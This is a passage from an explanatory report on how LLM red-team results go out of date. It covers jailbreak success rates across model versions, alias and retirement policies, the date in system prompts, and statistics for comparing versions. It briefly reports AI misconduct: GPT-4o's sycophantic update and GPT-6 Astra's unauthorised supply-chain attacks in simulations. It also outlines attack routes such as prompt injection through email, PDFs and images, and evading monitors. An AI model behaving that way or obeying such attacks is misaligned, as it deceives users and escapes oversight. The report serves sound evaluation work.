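Opus 4.8 failed most often on technical requests. Its attack success rate (ASR) on exploit development was 21.9%, compared with 0% for both Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst where an attacker could offer a plausible professional reason, with an ASR of 45.6% on psychological manipulation and 31.7% on white-collar crime. Fable 5 had the lowest overall ASR but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would have become much less vulnerable to requests for hacking help but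 more vulnerable to requests for help with fraud.

The child-safety results show that a partial re-test can mislead. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, failures under tree search fell from 76 (10.17%) to 41 (5.49%), which Franco takes as evidence that targeted fixes work. But failures under persuasion rose from 1 to 34, out of about 750 requests, so the total for the two attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75. A team that repeated only the tree search would have reported that failures had nearly halved, even though an attacker could have switched to persuasion.

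### More replies, or more harmful ones?

Fable 5 returned nothing at all to 44% of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. The ASR is therefore the product of two rates:

ASR = share of attempts that get a reply × share of replies that are harmful

For tree search, the figures in the table imply that Fable 5 replied to about 51.5% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 72.5%:

Fable 5: 51.5% × 9.74% ≈ 5.0%

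Fable 5.1: 72.5% × 12.07% ≈ 8.75%

If Fable 5.1 had replied as rarely as Fable 5, and the same share of its replies had been harmful, its attack success rate would have been about 6.2%. So roughly two-thirds of the increase under tree search came from the newer model replying more often. This assumes that the attempts Fable 5 left unanswered were about as dangerous as the rest, which may not be true.

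More frequent replies explain very little of the increase under persuasion, because the share of replies that were harmful rose almost fourteenfold, from 0.69% to 9.50%. Franco therefore treats the persuasion result as a real safety regression and the tree-search result as largely an effect of fewer refusals.

The full increase still matters to a company that deploys the model in both cases. Fable 5's empty replies did protect people, because they gave attackers nothing. But its tree-search score is also more fragile because it depends on those replies. If Anthropic loosened whatever caused them and changed nothing else, the ASR could rise to nearly 10%, about the same as for Opus 4.8.

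### Could the new attacker explain the difference?

Franco switched to a newer attacker model between testing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Both attackers were uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the first with 32 billion parameters and the second with 27 billion. A better attacker would raise the attack success rate even if Fable 5.1 were as robust as Fable 5.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a better attacker explains the whole difference. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, but the increase was far larger under persuasion. And Fable 5.1 looked safer on child safety under tree search, which a better attacker shouldn't have caused.

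The second reason seems the weakest. One attacker might be better than another specifically at persuasive writing, and tree search gives a poor writer several more chances, so the two attacks needn't benefit equally. Franco also overstates the contrast by saying the gap under tree search is "exactly zero" once empty replies are excluded, when the study's figures are 9.74% and 12.07%.

The tree search results are also harder to compare because the scorer changed. In the first round a separate model scored the replies during the search, and in the second the attacker scored them itself. The judges later confirmed 59.9% of the replies flagged for Fable 5 and 93.8% of those flagged for Fable 5.1, possibly because the second scorer was stricter. A search that stops at a reply the judges later reject can miss a more harmful one, so a stricter scorer could raise the confirmed ASR even if the model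 hadn't changed. The modest increase under tree search may therefore have little to do with the model.

The persuasion result is harder to attribute to the change of attacker. The new attacker would have to be 18 times as effective as the old one against the same model, which seems unlikely because the two attackers are models of similar size. Rerunning the persuasion attack on Fable 5 with the new attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so and claims only that the rate went up, not that it rose exactly 18-fold.

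Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) whether one judge or all five had to rule an attack successful. As that threshold rose, Fable 5.1's ASR went from 2.2 to 5 times Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher ASR than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough (10.39% against 9.91% for one vote), but Fable 5.1's was higher when at least three judges had to agree.

Franco dropped the repeated-rewriting attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost and never ran the fixed templates on it. The attackers also wrote new prompts for each model, so the study can't show whether the prompts that broke Fable 5 still work on Fable 5.1.

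### Replaying old attacks on new models

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether old attacks still work across four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models from 2024 to 2026. A program generated attacks against each model by altering and recombining earlier ones. It kept the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and a small judge model checked whether each reply was harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran this process three times per model, then tried each resulting set of attacks on the other three generations.

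| ASR | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks bred against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Bred attacks, cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Bred attacks, misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. All three runs on Gemma 3 had a higher attack success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and Gemma 3 also did worst on the plain requests. Mitra acknowledges that three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so they differ in more than their safety training.

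The results for individual subjects are less reliable, because a larger judge model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that the smaller one had labeled harmful. But the success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, which is too large a drop for judging errors of that size to explain. Gemma 4 improved less on misinformation, where attacks still succeeded about half the time.

When Mitra replayed the archived attacks on other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of them got harmful replies. These percentages include attacks that had failed on the model they were bred against. In Gemma 3's archive, 33.7% of the attacks had worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 also succeeded on Gemma 4.

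A replay overstates how many old attacks still work if the tester counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44% to 46% of the old attacks still worked on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, although most of the replies contained nothing harmful. Mitra counted this way in the first version of the paper, which made attacks seem to carry over 6 to 16 times as often as they did.

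Successful attacks might carry over more often between a model and its point release, because the two usually share more of their training than two Gemma generations do. Mitra's program also tuned each attack to one model, and attacks that rely on a more general weakness may carry over more often. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked directly on frontier systems.

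### Evidence that defences are improving

In some tests, newer models resist jailbreaks better than older ones. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models from Meta and eight GPT models from OpenAI, using 60 harmful questions. It counted an attack as successful only if the model understood what the attacker wanted and gave a complete answer. The attack success rate generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within each family.

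This is consistent with Franco's results. Developers can read about a published method and train against it, so newer models should resist older methods. In Franco's tests, fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But a falling attack success rate for 11 known methods doesn't show how a new model handles a method that its developer hasn't seen.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long AISI's experts took to break two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across most harmful requests in a category, and found one for biological misuse in each system. The first system took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to invent a new attack.

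AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one replaced the other, so they may come from different companies. The comparison also covers only biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times for the latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

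Later tests suggest that strong defences now cover hacking requests but can still be broken. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably GPT-5.5, which had been released a few weeks earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

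The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports finding no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Someone has since, or separately, found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

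FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and the 620 jailbreaks that Franco confirmed on the same model can both be right, because FAR.AI was looking for one reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while Franco counted single harmful replies on any subject. In cybersecurity, the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models succeeded on Fable 5 only four times in about 1,450 attempts. Fable 5 could well have strong defences against serious hacking requests and still help somebody write misinformation.

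### Why the results move

Further refusal training can change red-team results a lot from one release to the next. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the increase to new training techniques. OpenAI built the test set, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles the training examples.

Such training doesn't necessarily improve every kind of refusal, because it adjusts the same weights that control the model's other behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's first launch candidate refused hardly any of SecureBio's DNA-screening requests, unlike earlier OpenAI models. Better resistance to jailbreaks also doesn't make a model safer in every respect. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

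Developers also train models to refuse fewer legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Anthropic's efforts to reduce Fable 5's false alarms may be why Fable 5.1 replied to more of Franco's attempts, but Franco's data don't show whether the empty replies came from the model or from a filter around it.

Changing a model's filters can affect red-team results even more than changing the model itself. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs that a user is seeking help with hacking. AISI attributes the progress it saw in biology to extra layers of this kind, new safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks. A filter built for biology doesn't block fraud requests, which helps explain why Davies' team needed five hours for one subject and 10 minutes for others.

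The tester's account can also affect results. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red team that sends thousands of harmful requests from one account might get flagged and then find the model stricter than an ordinary attacker would on the first try.

Greater capability can make a model more or less vulnerable to attack. A more capable model might recognise an attack that fools a weaker one. But Huang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones, because the small models couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions. AISI points out that an attacker could also converse with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark explained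 only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that companies' investment in defences has mattered far more than how capable their models are.

Capability also determines how much damage a jailbreak can do. GPT-6 Astra, like GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. With safeguards switched off, it succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both well over twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up error made the attack easier than AISI had intended. Still, a successful jailbreak of Astra could give an attacker abilities that no jailbreak of Sol could, so the danger may have grown even though Astra is harder to jailbreak.

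The cause of the regression in Gemma 3 has not been established. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma model to handle images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that the new architecture disrupted earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also handles images, and it did best of all. Mitra doesn't rule out changes in the training data or safety training, or that the model's greater capability gave the attack program more to exploit.

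### Known attacks and current risk

An old red-team result stays useful to a security team much longer as a list of attacks to try again than as an estimate of how often attacks succeed now.

Replaying known attacks takes little effort and catches holes that an update has reopened. OpenAI runs this regression test on Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and also runs new attacks with its latest automated attackers. Replaying old attacks finds fewer holes over time, partly because testers usually report their attacks and developers fix the holes. Davies told The New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Software security teams likewise keep old entries on their vulnerability lists even after most systems have the patch.

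A pass on the old list is much weaker evidence than a failure. If an old attack works on the new version, the team knows that the hole is open. If it fails, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or may only have taught the model to recognise that particular attack. Mitra's replays show how wrong an estimate based on old attacks can be:

| Target | Old attacks from other generations | Attacks bred against the target |
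|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 4.7% to 7.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.5% to 6.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 12.3% |

In every row, new attacks succeeded at least 2.7 times as often as old ones, and five to seven times as often for Gemma 3. New attacks also succeeded more than 1.5 times as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 1, although the old attacks would have made the two models look about equally safe.

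Using the old version's success rate for the new version, without replaying any attacks, can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Using Fable 5's 2.72% for Fable 5.1 would have given a third of the measured rate, and about one-eighteenth for persuasion alone. Using Gemma 3's 33.7% for Gemma 4 would have given almost three times the measured rate.

An estimate can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of even the best-defended systems, so a test from January could have understated the risk by March. The problem is clearest with open-weight models, because their developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Attacks that work on those copies keep working, and people can add new ones as they discover them.

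### Why results have no single half-life

The evidence so far does not show that red-team results change at a fairly steady rate, or always in the same direction, from one version to the next. Without both, it doesn't make sense for a security team to assume that a result loses half its value every few months and to set an expiry date for each test on that basis.

Simple arithmetic on the published figures gives very different rates of change between versions. If AISI's two systems lay on a smooth curve, the effort needed to jailbreak a model in biology would have doubled about every five weeks. In the less than three months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion doubled about every three weeks, while child-safety failures under tree search nearly halved. Across the Gemma generations, the attack success rate hardly changed, then rose, then fell.

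The studies are hard to compare partly because they measure different things. Franco, Mitra and Huang and colleagues count successes, AISI counts hours and FAR.AI counts dollars. An attack that takes 40 times as long to find may succeed just as often once found, as both of AISI's biology jailbreaks did. In that case, an ASR that includes only the final attack would show no improvement.

Results also change suddenly when a developer releases a new version or adjusts a filter, or when somebody publishes a new attack. A result may still hold after a month without any of these changes, but a single release can overturn it in a day. The long-run improvement that Huang and colleagues describe doesn't help much in predicting how the next release will do, because the average over many versions can improve even if one of them is much worse.

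A better estimate would require testing many successive versions from one developer with the same attacker, judges and requests. Franco compared only one model with its direct successor, and changed the attacker in between. Even a long series of tests would describe only that attacker, and testers would have to keep the requests secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. The share of a fixed attack list that still works after each release would be easier to track. It should mostly fall as developers fix what testers report. This would measure how quickly a developer fixes known vulnerabilities, which would help customers choose a supplier, but a developer could block every attack on the list and still release a version like Fable 5.1.

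## Can a result go out of date while the model's name stays the same?

Yes. The model name in a customer's settings specifies at most which weights are used, and some names don't specify even that. Everything else that affects a red-team result can change while the name stays the same: the provider's filters, the hidden text around each request, the known attacks and the tools the customer connects.

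### The first measurements of drift

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. Of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a well-known role-play jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%. Anyone still relying on the March jailbreak results in June would have overstated GPT-4's answer rate by a factor of about two and a half, but would have been about right for GPT-3.5.

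Some of the measured drift came from the grading. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test didn't remove them. A change of format could also cause the judge in a red-team test to misgrade responses.

The March and June versions of GPT-4 also had their own dated identifiers. Customers who had chosen the March identifier could stay on that version for a time, while OpenAI redirected the plain name "gpt-4" to the June version. Much of what users experienced as drift was therefore a switch between snapshots, which customers can now usually avoid. Providers and researchers have since documented changes in behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

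### Names that point to a new snapshot

An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. One current example is chat-latest, which gives developers a model that OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI redirected it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The kind of model also changed, from ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model for paying subscribers in August. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

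A version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. OpenAI released the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and redirected it 13 days later, according to the spring entries in its *Changelog*. According to a copy of OpenAI's API reference on Apidog, OpenAI counts changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible, so it can redirect an alias without changing its API version.

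Anthropic used to have similar aliases. In October 2025, it typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. This changed with the Claude 4.6 generation in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that customers often misread the new names. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name.

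A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a dated snapshot for GPT-5.5 (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23) but none for the GPT-5.6 models. A customer who wants to stay on one version of a GPT-5.6 model may therefore have no dated name to choose.

In late 2025, Google told developers that a stable Gemini name pointed to one specific model that would usually not change, and that it would give two weeks' notice before changing the model behind a name ending in "latest". The model behind a preview name can change too. According to AI Model Tracker, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and pointed its name, gemini-3-pro-preview, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so software that still requested version 3 got version 3.1.

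### Notice and retirement

Even a fixed name stops working eventually. The main rules in late 2026 were:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Dated names | All names from Claude 4.6 on, and dated names before that | Stable names, usually |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | Varies by model and platform |
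| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Usually fail on Google Cloud, but Google has rerouted some on the Gemini API |

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it gave only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and a user on OpenAI's forum complained that this was less than the required notice. ChatGPT follows a separate timetable. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but left the API unchanged.

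Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives Claude Opus 4.5 exactly the minimum 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. The schedule doesn't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud, because Amazon and Google set their own dates. Google's own models can also have different dates on different platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a forum user points out that the Gemini API documentation listed no shutdown date for that model, while Google's business platform listed 20 October 2026.

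Automatic rerouting is riskier than a failed request because the software keeps working, so testers can mistake a test of the new model for a test of the old one. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon and the Gemini 2.5 models as it phases them out. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. After such an upgrade, a security team's test report from last year may be filed under a deployment that now runs a different model.

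Researchers also have to finish their comparisons before a model is retired. Franco can still rerun the persuasion attack on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, because Anthropic won't retire the model before 9 June 2027. Once it is retired, outsiders probably won't be able to. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models keeps researchers from using them in comparative studies, and says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

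### Changes to a live product

The best-known sudden change in a live product was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to Fortune (2026), critics found that version "borderline sycophantic".

OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During training it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

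Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a user who chose "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have talked to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with a new system prompt, and then the old model again. A red-team result from that week would be hard to interpret without the exact time of each test. Developers who used a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API kept the version they had chosen.

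A dated or versioned name doesn't rule out every such change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of GPT-6 Astra, on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how both models processed images. The names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. In March it had fixed a similar bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

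Such a fix could easily change a red-team result. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a picture and the model can't read them because of the bug. The attack fails, and the tester records that the model resisted it. After the fix, the model can read the instructions and may follow them. OpenAI hasn't reported any effect on jailbreaks, but a tester who used images during those three days would have good reason to repeat those tests.

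Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next token. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as minor. They probably are for ordinary customers, but a small adjustment to the classifiers could decide whether a red team's borderline request gets through.

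### The date in the system prompt

For many models, the software that formats each request automatically reads the current date from the computer's clock and adds it in hidden text before the user's first message. A tester who sends the same prompts on Monday and Tuesday may therefore send the model two different inputs.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured how the date setting affects stored jailbreaks. They collected 786 attacks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, when the date was set to 26 April 2026. Rerunning the attacks with that date reproduced all 786 replies exactly. When they changed only the date, trying eight others chosen at random from 2024 to 2026, between 15% and 32% of the attacks stopped working at each date.

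More than half of the attacks (54.3%) failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. For most attacks, a single failure didn't mean that the weakness was gone. The result also depended on the type of attack. Between 58% and 93% of the stored attacks that used nested fictional scenes still worked, depending on the date, compared with 81% to 93% of those that rewrote the request and placed it in another task.

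This seriously complicates replaying old jailbreaks after an update. If a fifth of a team's list stops working, the developer may have fixed those weaknesses, or the change in date may have caused the failures. Replaying each attack at several dates would help distinguish between these explanations.

Zahran and colleagues started with attacks that had succeeded, so a new date could only turn successes into failures. Some attacks that had failed in April might have worked on another date, but the study didn't count those. The 32% figure therefore doesn't mean that a model becomes a third safer on some days. In the study's tests of ordinary benchmark questions, changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but most of the switches cancelled out, so the total score typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. The overall attack success rate may be similarly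 stable. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often the study's six models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

A filter's accuracy can also depend on the date. The researchers trained simple monitors to detect harmful prompts by reading Llama-3.2-3B's internal activity. With the date set to mid-December 2024 or mid-January, the monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% at the date used to calibrate them. GPT-5.6's classifiers also read internal activity, but nobody has shown that the date affects them.

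The jailbreak results come from two small Llama models. The second was less sensitive, and 84% to 90% of the attacks on it still worked at other dates. Both models always output the most likely next token, which removes the randomness of a normal chat service. On a large hosted model, the effect could be smaller, or random variation could hide it.

Testers rarely control for the date. None of the 11 widely used evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. Of 16 published papers that used a model with an automatic date, 13 named the graphics processor but none gave the date. Testers can easily set the date by hand on a downloaded model, but the provider of a hosted model may insert one that the customer cannot see or change.

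Changing the batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together) also switched 4.2% of benchmark answers between right and wrong, about the same as moving the date by one day. Providers often adjust their serving systems. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing its weights. OpenAI reported no change in behaviour, but a model's answers can change even when its weights don't.

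### New attacks on an old model

Even if the provider and the customer change nothing, a new attack can raise the success rate. In the invented example near the beginning, the team confirmed successes on 6 of 200 harmful requests, or 3%. Suppose that two months later somebody publishes a method that works on 20 of the same 200 requests, including 4 of the original 6. An attacker who knows both methods can now get harmful answers to 22 of the 200, or 11%, from the same system.

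As long as the system stays the same, people can find new jailbreaks while the old ones keep working, so a confirmed jailbreak stays valid longer than a failed attempt. Publishing a difficult attack can also make it easy to repeat. Someone with the finished version of the jailbreak that took AISI's experts over seven hours could presumably use it in minutes.

Attackers also benefit from progress in AI, because a better attacker model can make an old method more effective without any new idea. As such models get cheaper to run, the same budget buys more attempts.

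Providers can respond to a published attack by adding a filter that blocks it, without changing the model's name. An earlier red-team result can then overstate the model's vulnerability to that attack and still understate its vulnerability to others.

### Tools, documents and permissions

Customers often change more about a deployed system than the provider does. Suppose a company tests an assistant that answers employees' questions from an internal handbook, then a month later connects it to the support inbox to draft replies. The test didn't cover attacks by email, but now anyone who can email the company can put text in front of the model, including instructions disguised as a customer's complaint.

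Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that outsiders can also plant instructions in PDFs, support tickets and code repositories. An instruction that the assistant saves to memory today may affect a conversation next week. Attackers may also tamper with the tool descriptions that a model reads. A company can therefore expose its assistant to new attacks just by adding a document or updating a tool.

Developers can now make such changes quickly. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let them replace an agent's tools mid-session, and some of the new tools are available from the model's next step. On the same day, it introduced a setting that lets a model approve or deny some of an agent's requests to use tools. If a person reviewed those requests during a company's red-team test, turning on the setting removes a safeguard that the test included.

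Extra permissions can raise the risk even if the attack success rate stays the same. Attacks might succeed 3% of the time both before and after a company lets an agent edit customer records, but afterwards a successful attack could alter those records. Adding documents can also change the risk. If a company adds salary files to a search index, employees may be able to see them without any jailbreak.

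### What a fixed name keeps constant

A team that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware can keep everything the same, including the date, and repeat a test exactly. A hosted model's fixed name normally guarantees little beyond unchanged weights, and customers have to trust the provider even on that because they can't inspect the weights.

The fixed name is still well worth using. A customer who asks for Fable 5 by its fixed name won't move to the more easily jailbroken Fable 5.1 by accident. But the name alone isn't enough to identify what a team tested. To be as repeatable as the provider allows, a test record needs:

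- the exact model name, the platform and the API version, with the date and time of every request;
- the complete input as far as the tester can see it, including the system prompt, any date in it, earlier messages, retrieved documents and stored memories;
- the tools available to the model, their descriptions and permissions, and which actions needed a person's approval;
- the settings for randomness, reasoning effort and length of reply, or a note that the provider doesn't allow the tester to choose them;
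- the kind of account, including any special access or safety flags the tester knows of;
- the attack method and its version, the attacker model, every prompt it sent and the number of tries;
- the judge's name and instructions, the threshold for a success and the treatment of empty replies;
- every reply in full, with any refusal notice and the name of the model that produced it.

When a classifier in Fable 5 declines a request, Anthropic returns the refusal as a technically successful response that identifies the classifier, so a script that checks only for error codes would count it as an ordinary answer. The customer can also choose to have another Claude model take over after a refusal, and the record should show whether that option was on.

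Testers have also lost some control over randomness. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature, the setting that determines how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic removed the setting from the API version of 21 October 2026. A test that relied on a temperature of zero to make answers more repeatable can't run unchanged on these systems.

The team should also keep the record somewhere it controls. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform and for the feature that stored customers' reusable prompts. After a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer send it attacks, but a team that kept the full replies can still regrade them with a stricter or more accurate judge.

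## How can testers tell a real change from noise?

To tell whether a new version is easier to jailbreak, testers can attack it and the old version side by side under the same conditions, then check whether the difference in success rates is larger than chance would usually produce. A stored score for the old version isn't a reliable baseline, because the filters, the date in the prompt, the attacker or the judge may have changed since. A success rate of a few percent often depends on only a handful of replies, so it can shift by chance.

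### One run for the model and one for the attacker

When a provider releases a successor to a snapshot that a team has already tested, the team should send the same requests to both snapshots, with the same attacker, number of tries, system prompt, kind of account and date. Alternating between the two is better than testing one after the other, because a filter update partway through will then affect both sets of results. One judge should grade all the replies without being told which snapshot produced them. The team has to do this before the provider retires the old snapshot.

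This run shows whether the model has changed. It doesn't show how well the new version resists today's attacks, because the attacker dates from the spring. For that, the team needs a second run with the newest attacker it can get, ideally against both snapshots again. In an invented example, the four attack success rates (ASRs) might be:

| | Spring attacker | Newest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 3% | 6% |
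| New snapshot | 4% | 9% |

The model changes down each column and the attacker changes across each row, so each comparison varies only one of them. The new snapshot does slightly worse than the old one against the old attacker and clearly worse against the new attacker, where its 9% ASR is the best estimate of the current risk. If the team hadn't retested the old snapshot, it would know only that the ASR rose from 3% in spring to 9% today, and couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the model.

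### How many requests a comparison needs

Two equally safe versions will rarely get exactly the same score. Testers usually call a difference significant if equally safe versions would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of requests needed for each version is then roughly:

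n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true ASRs of the two versions, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 3% to 8%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 320

| Rise in the true ASR | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| 3% to 8% | about 320 |
| 3% to 6% | about 750 |
| 3% to 5% | about 1,500 |
| 3% to 4% | about 5,300 |

Detecting a one-point rise takes more than 16 times as many requests as detecting a five-point rise, because the formula squares the gap. With 200 requests per version, as in the invented example near the beginning, a team would miss a rise from 3% to 8% about four times in ten.

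A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true ASR is zero. If the true ASR is 1%, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true ASR is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which is 1% after 300 attempts and 6% after 50.

A single confirmed jailbreak, however, proves that a weakness exists, whatever the sample size. A team that only wants to find and report weaknesses can ignore most of this arithmetic.

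### Comparing request by request

A team that sends the same requests to both versions can do better than compare two totals. Suppose it sends 500 requests, and attacks succeed on 15 of them with the old version and 27 with the new one:

| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 465 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 7 |

The 472 requests with the same result on both versions don't help to show which is safer. If the versions were equally safe, the other 28 should split about evenly between newly broken and newly fixed. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether they do:

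z = (20 − 8) ÷ √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the new version is probably worse. If the team had treated the two totals as separate samples, z would have been about 1.9, just short of significance.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose an exact form of this test for checking whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers compress it or speed it up. For the 28 changed requests, the exact result is the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 20 times in 28 tosses, which is 1.8%. When two models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on a tenth of them, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Red teams gain less from pairing because attack success rates are much lower, and in the 500-request example the factor is 1.2.

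Pairing can still save a lot of requests. If only 3% of requests change their result between versions, detecting a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 2,400 requests instead of 5,300.

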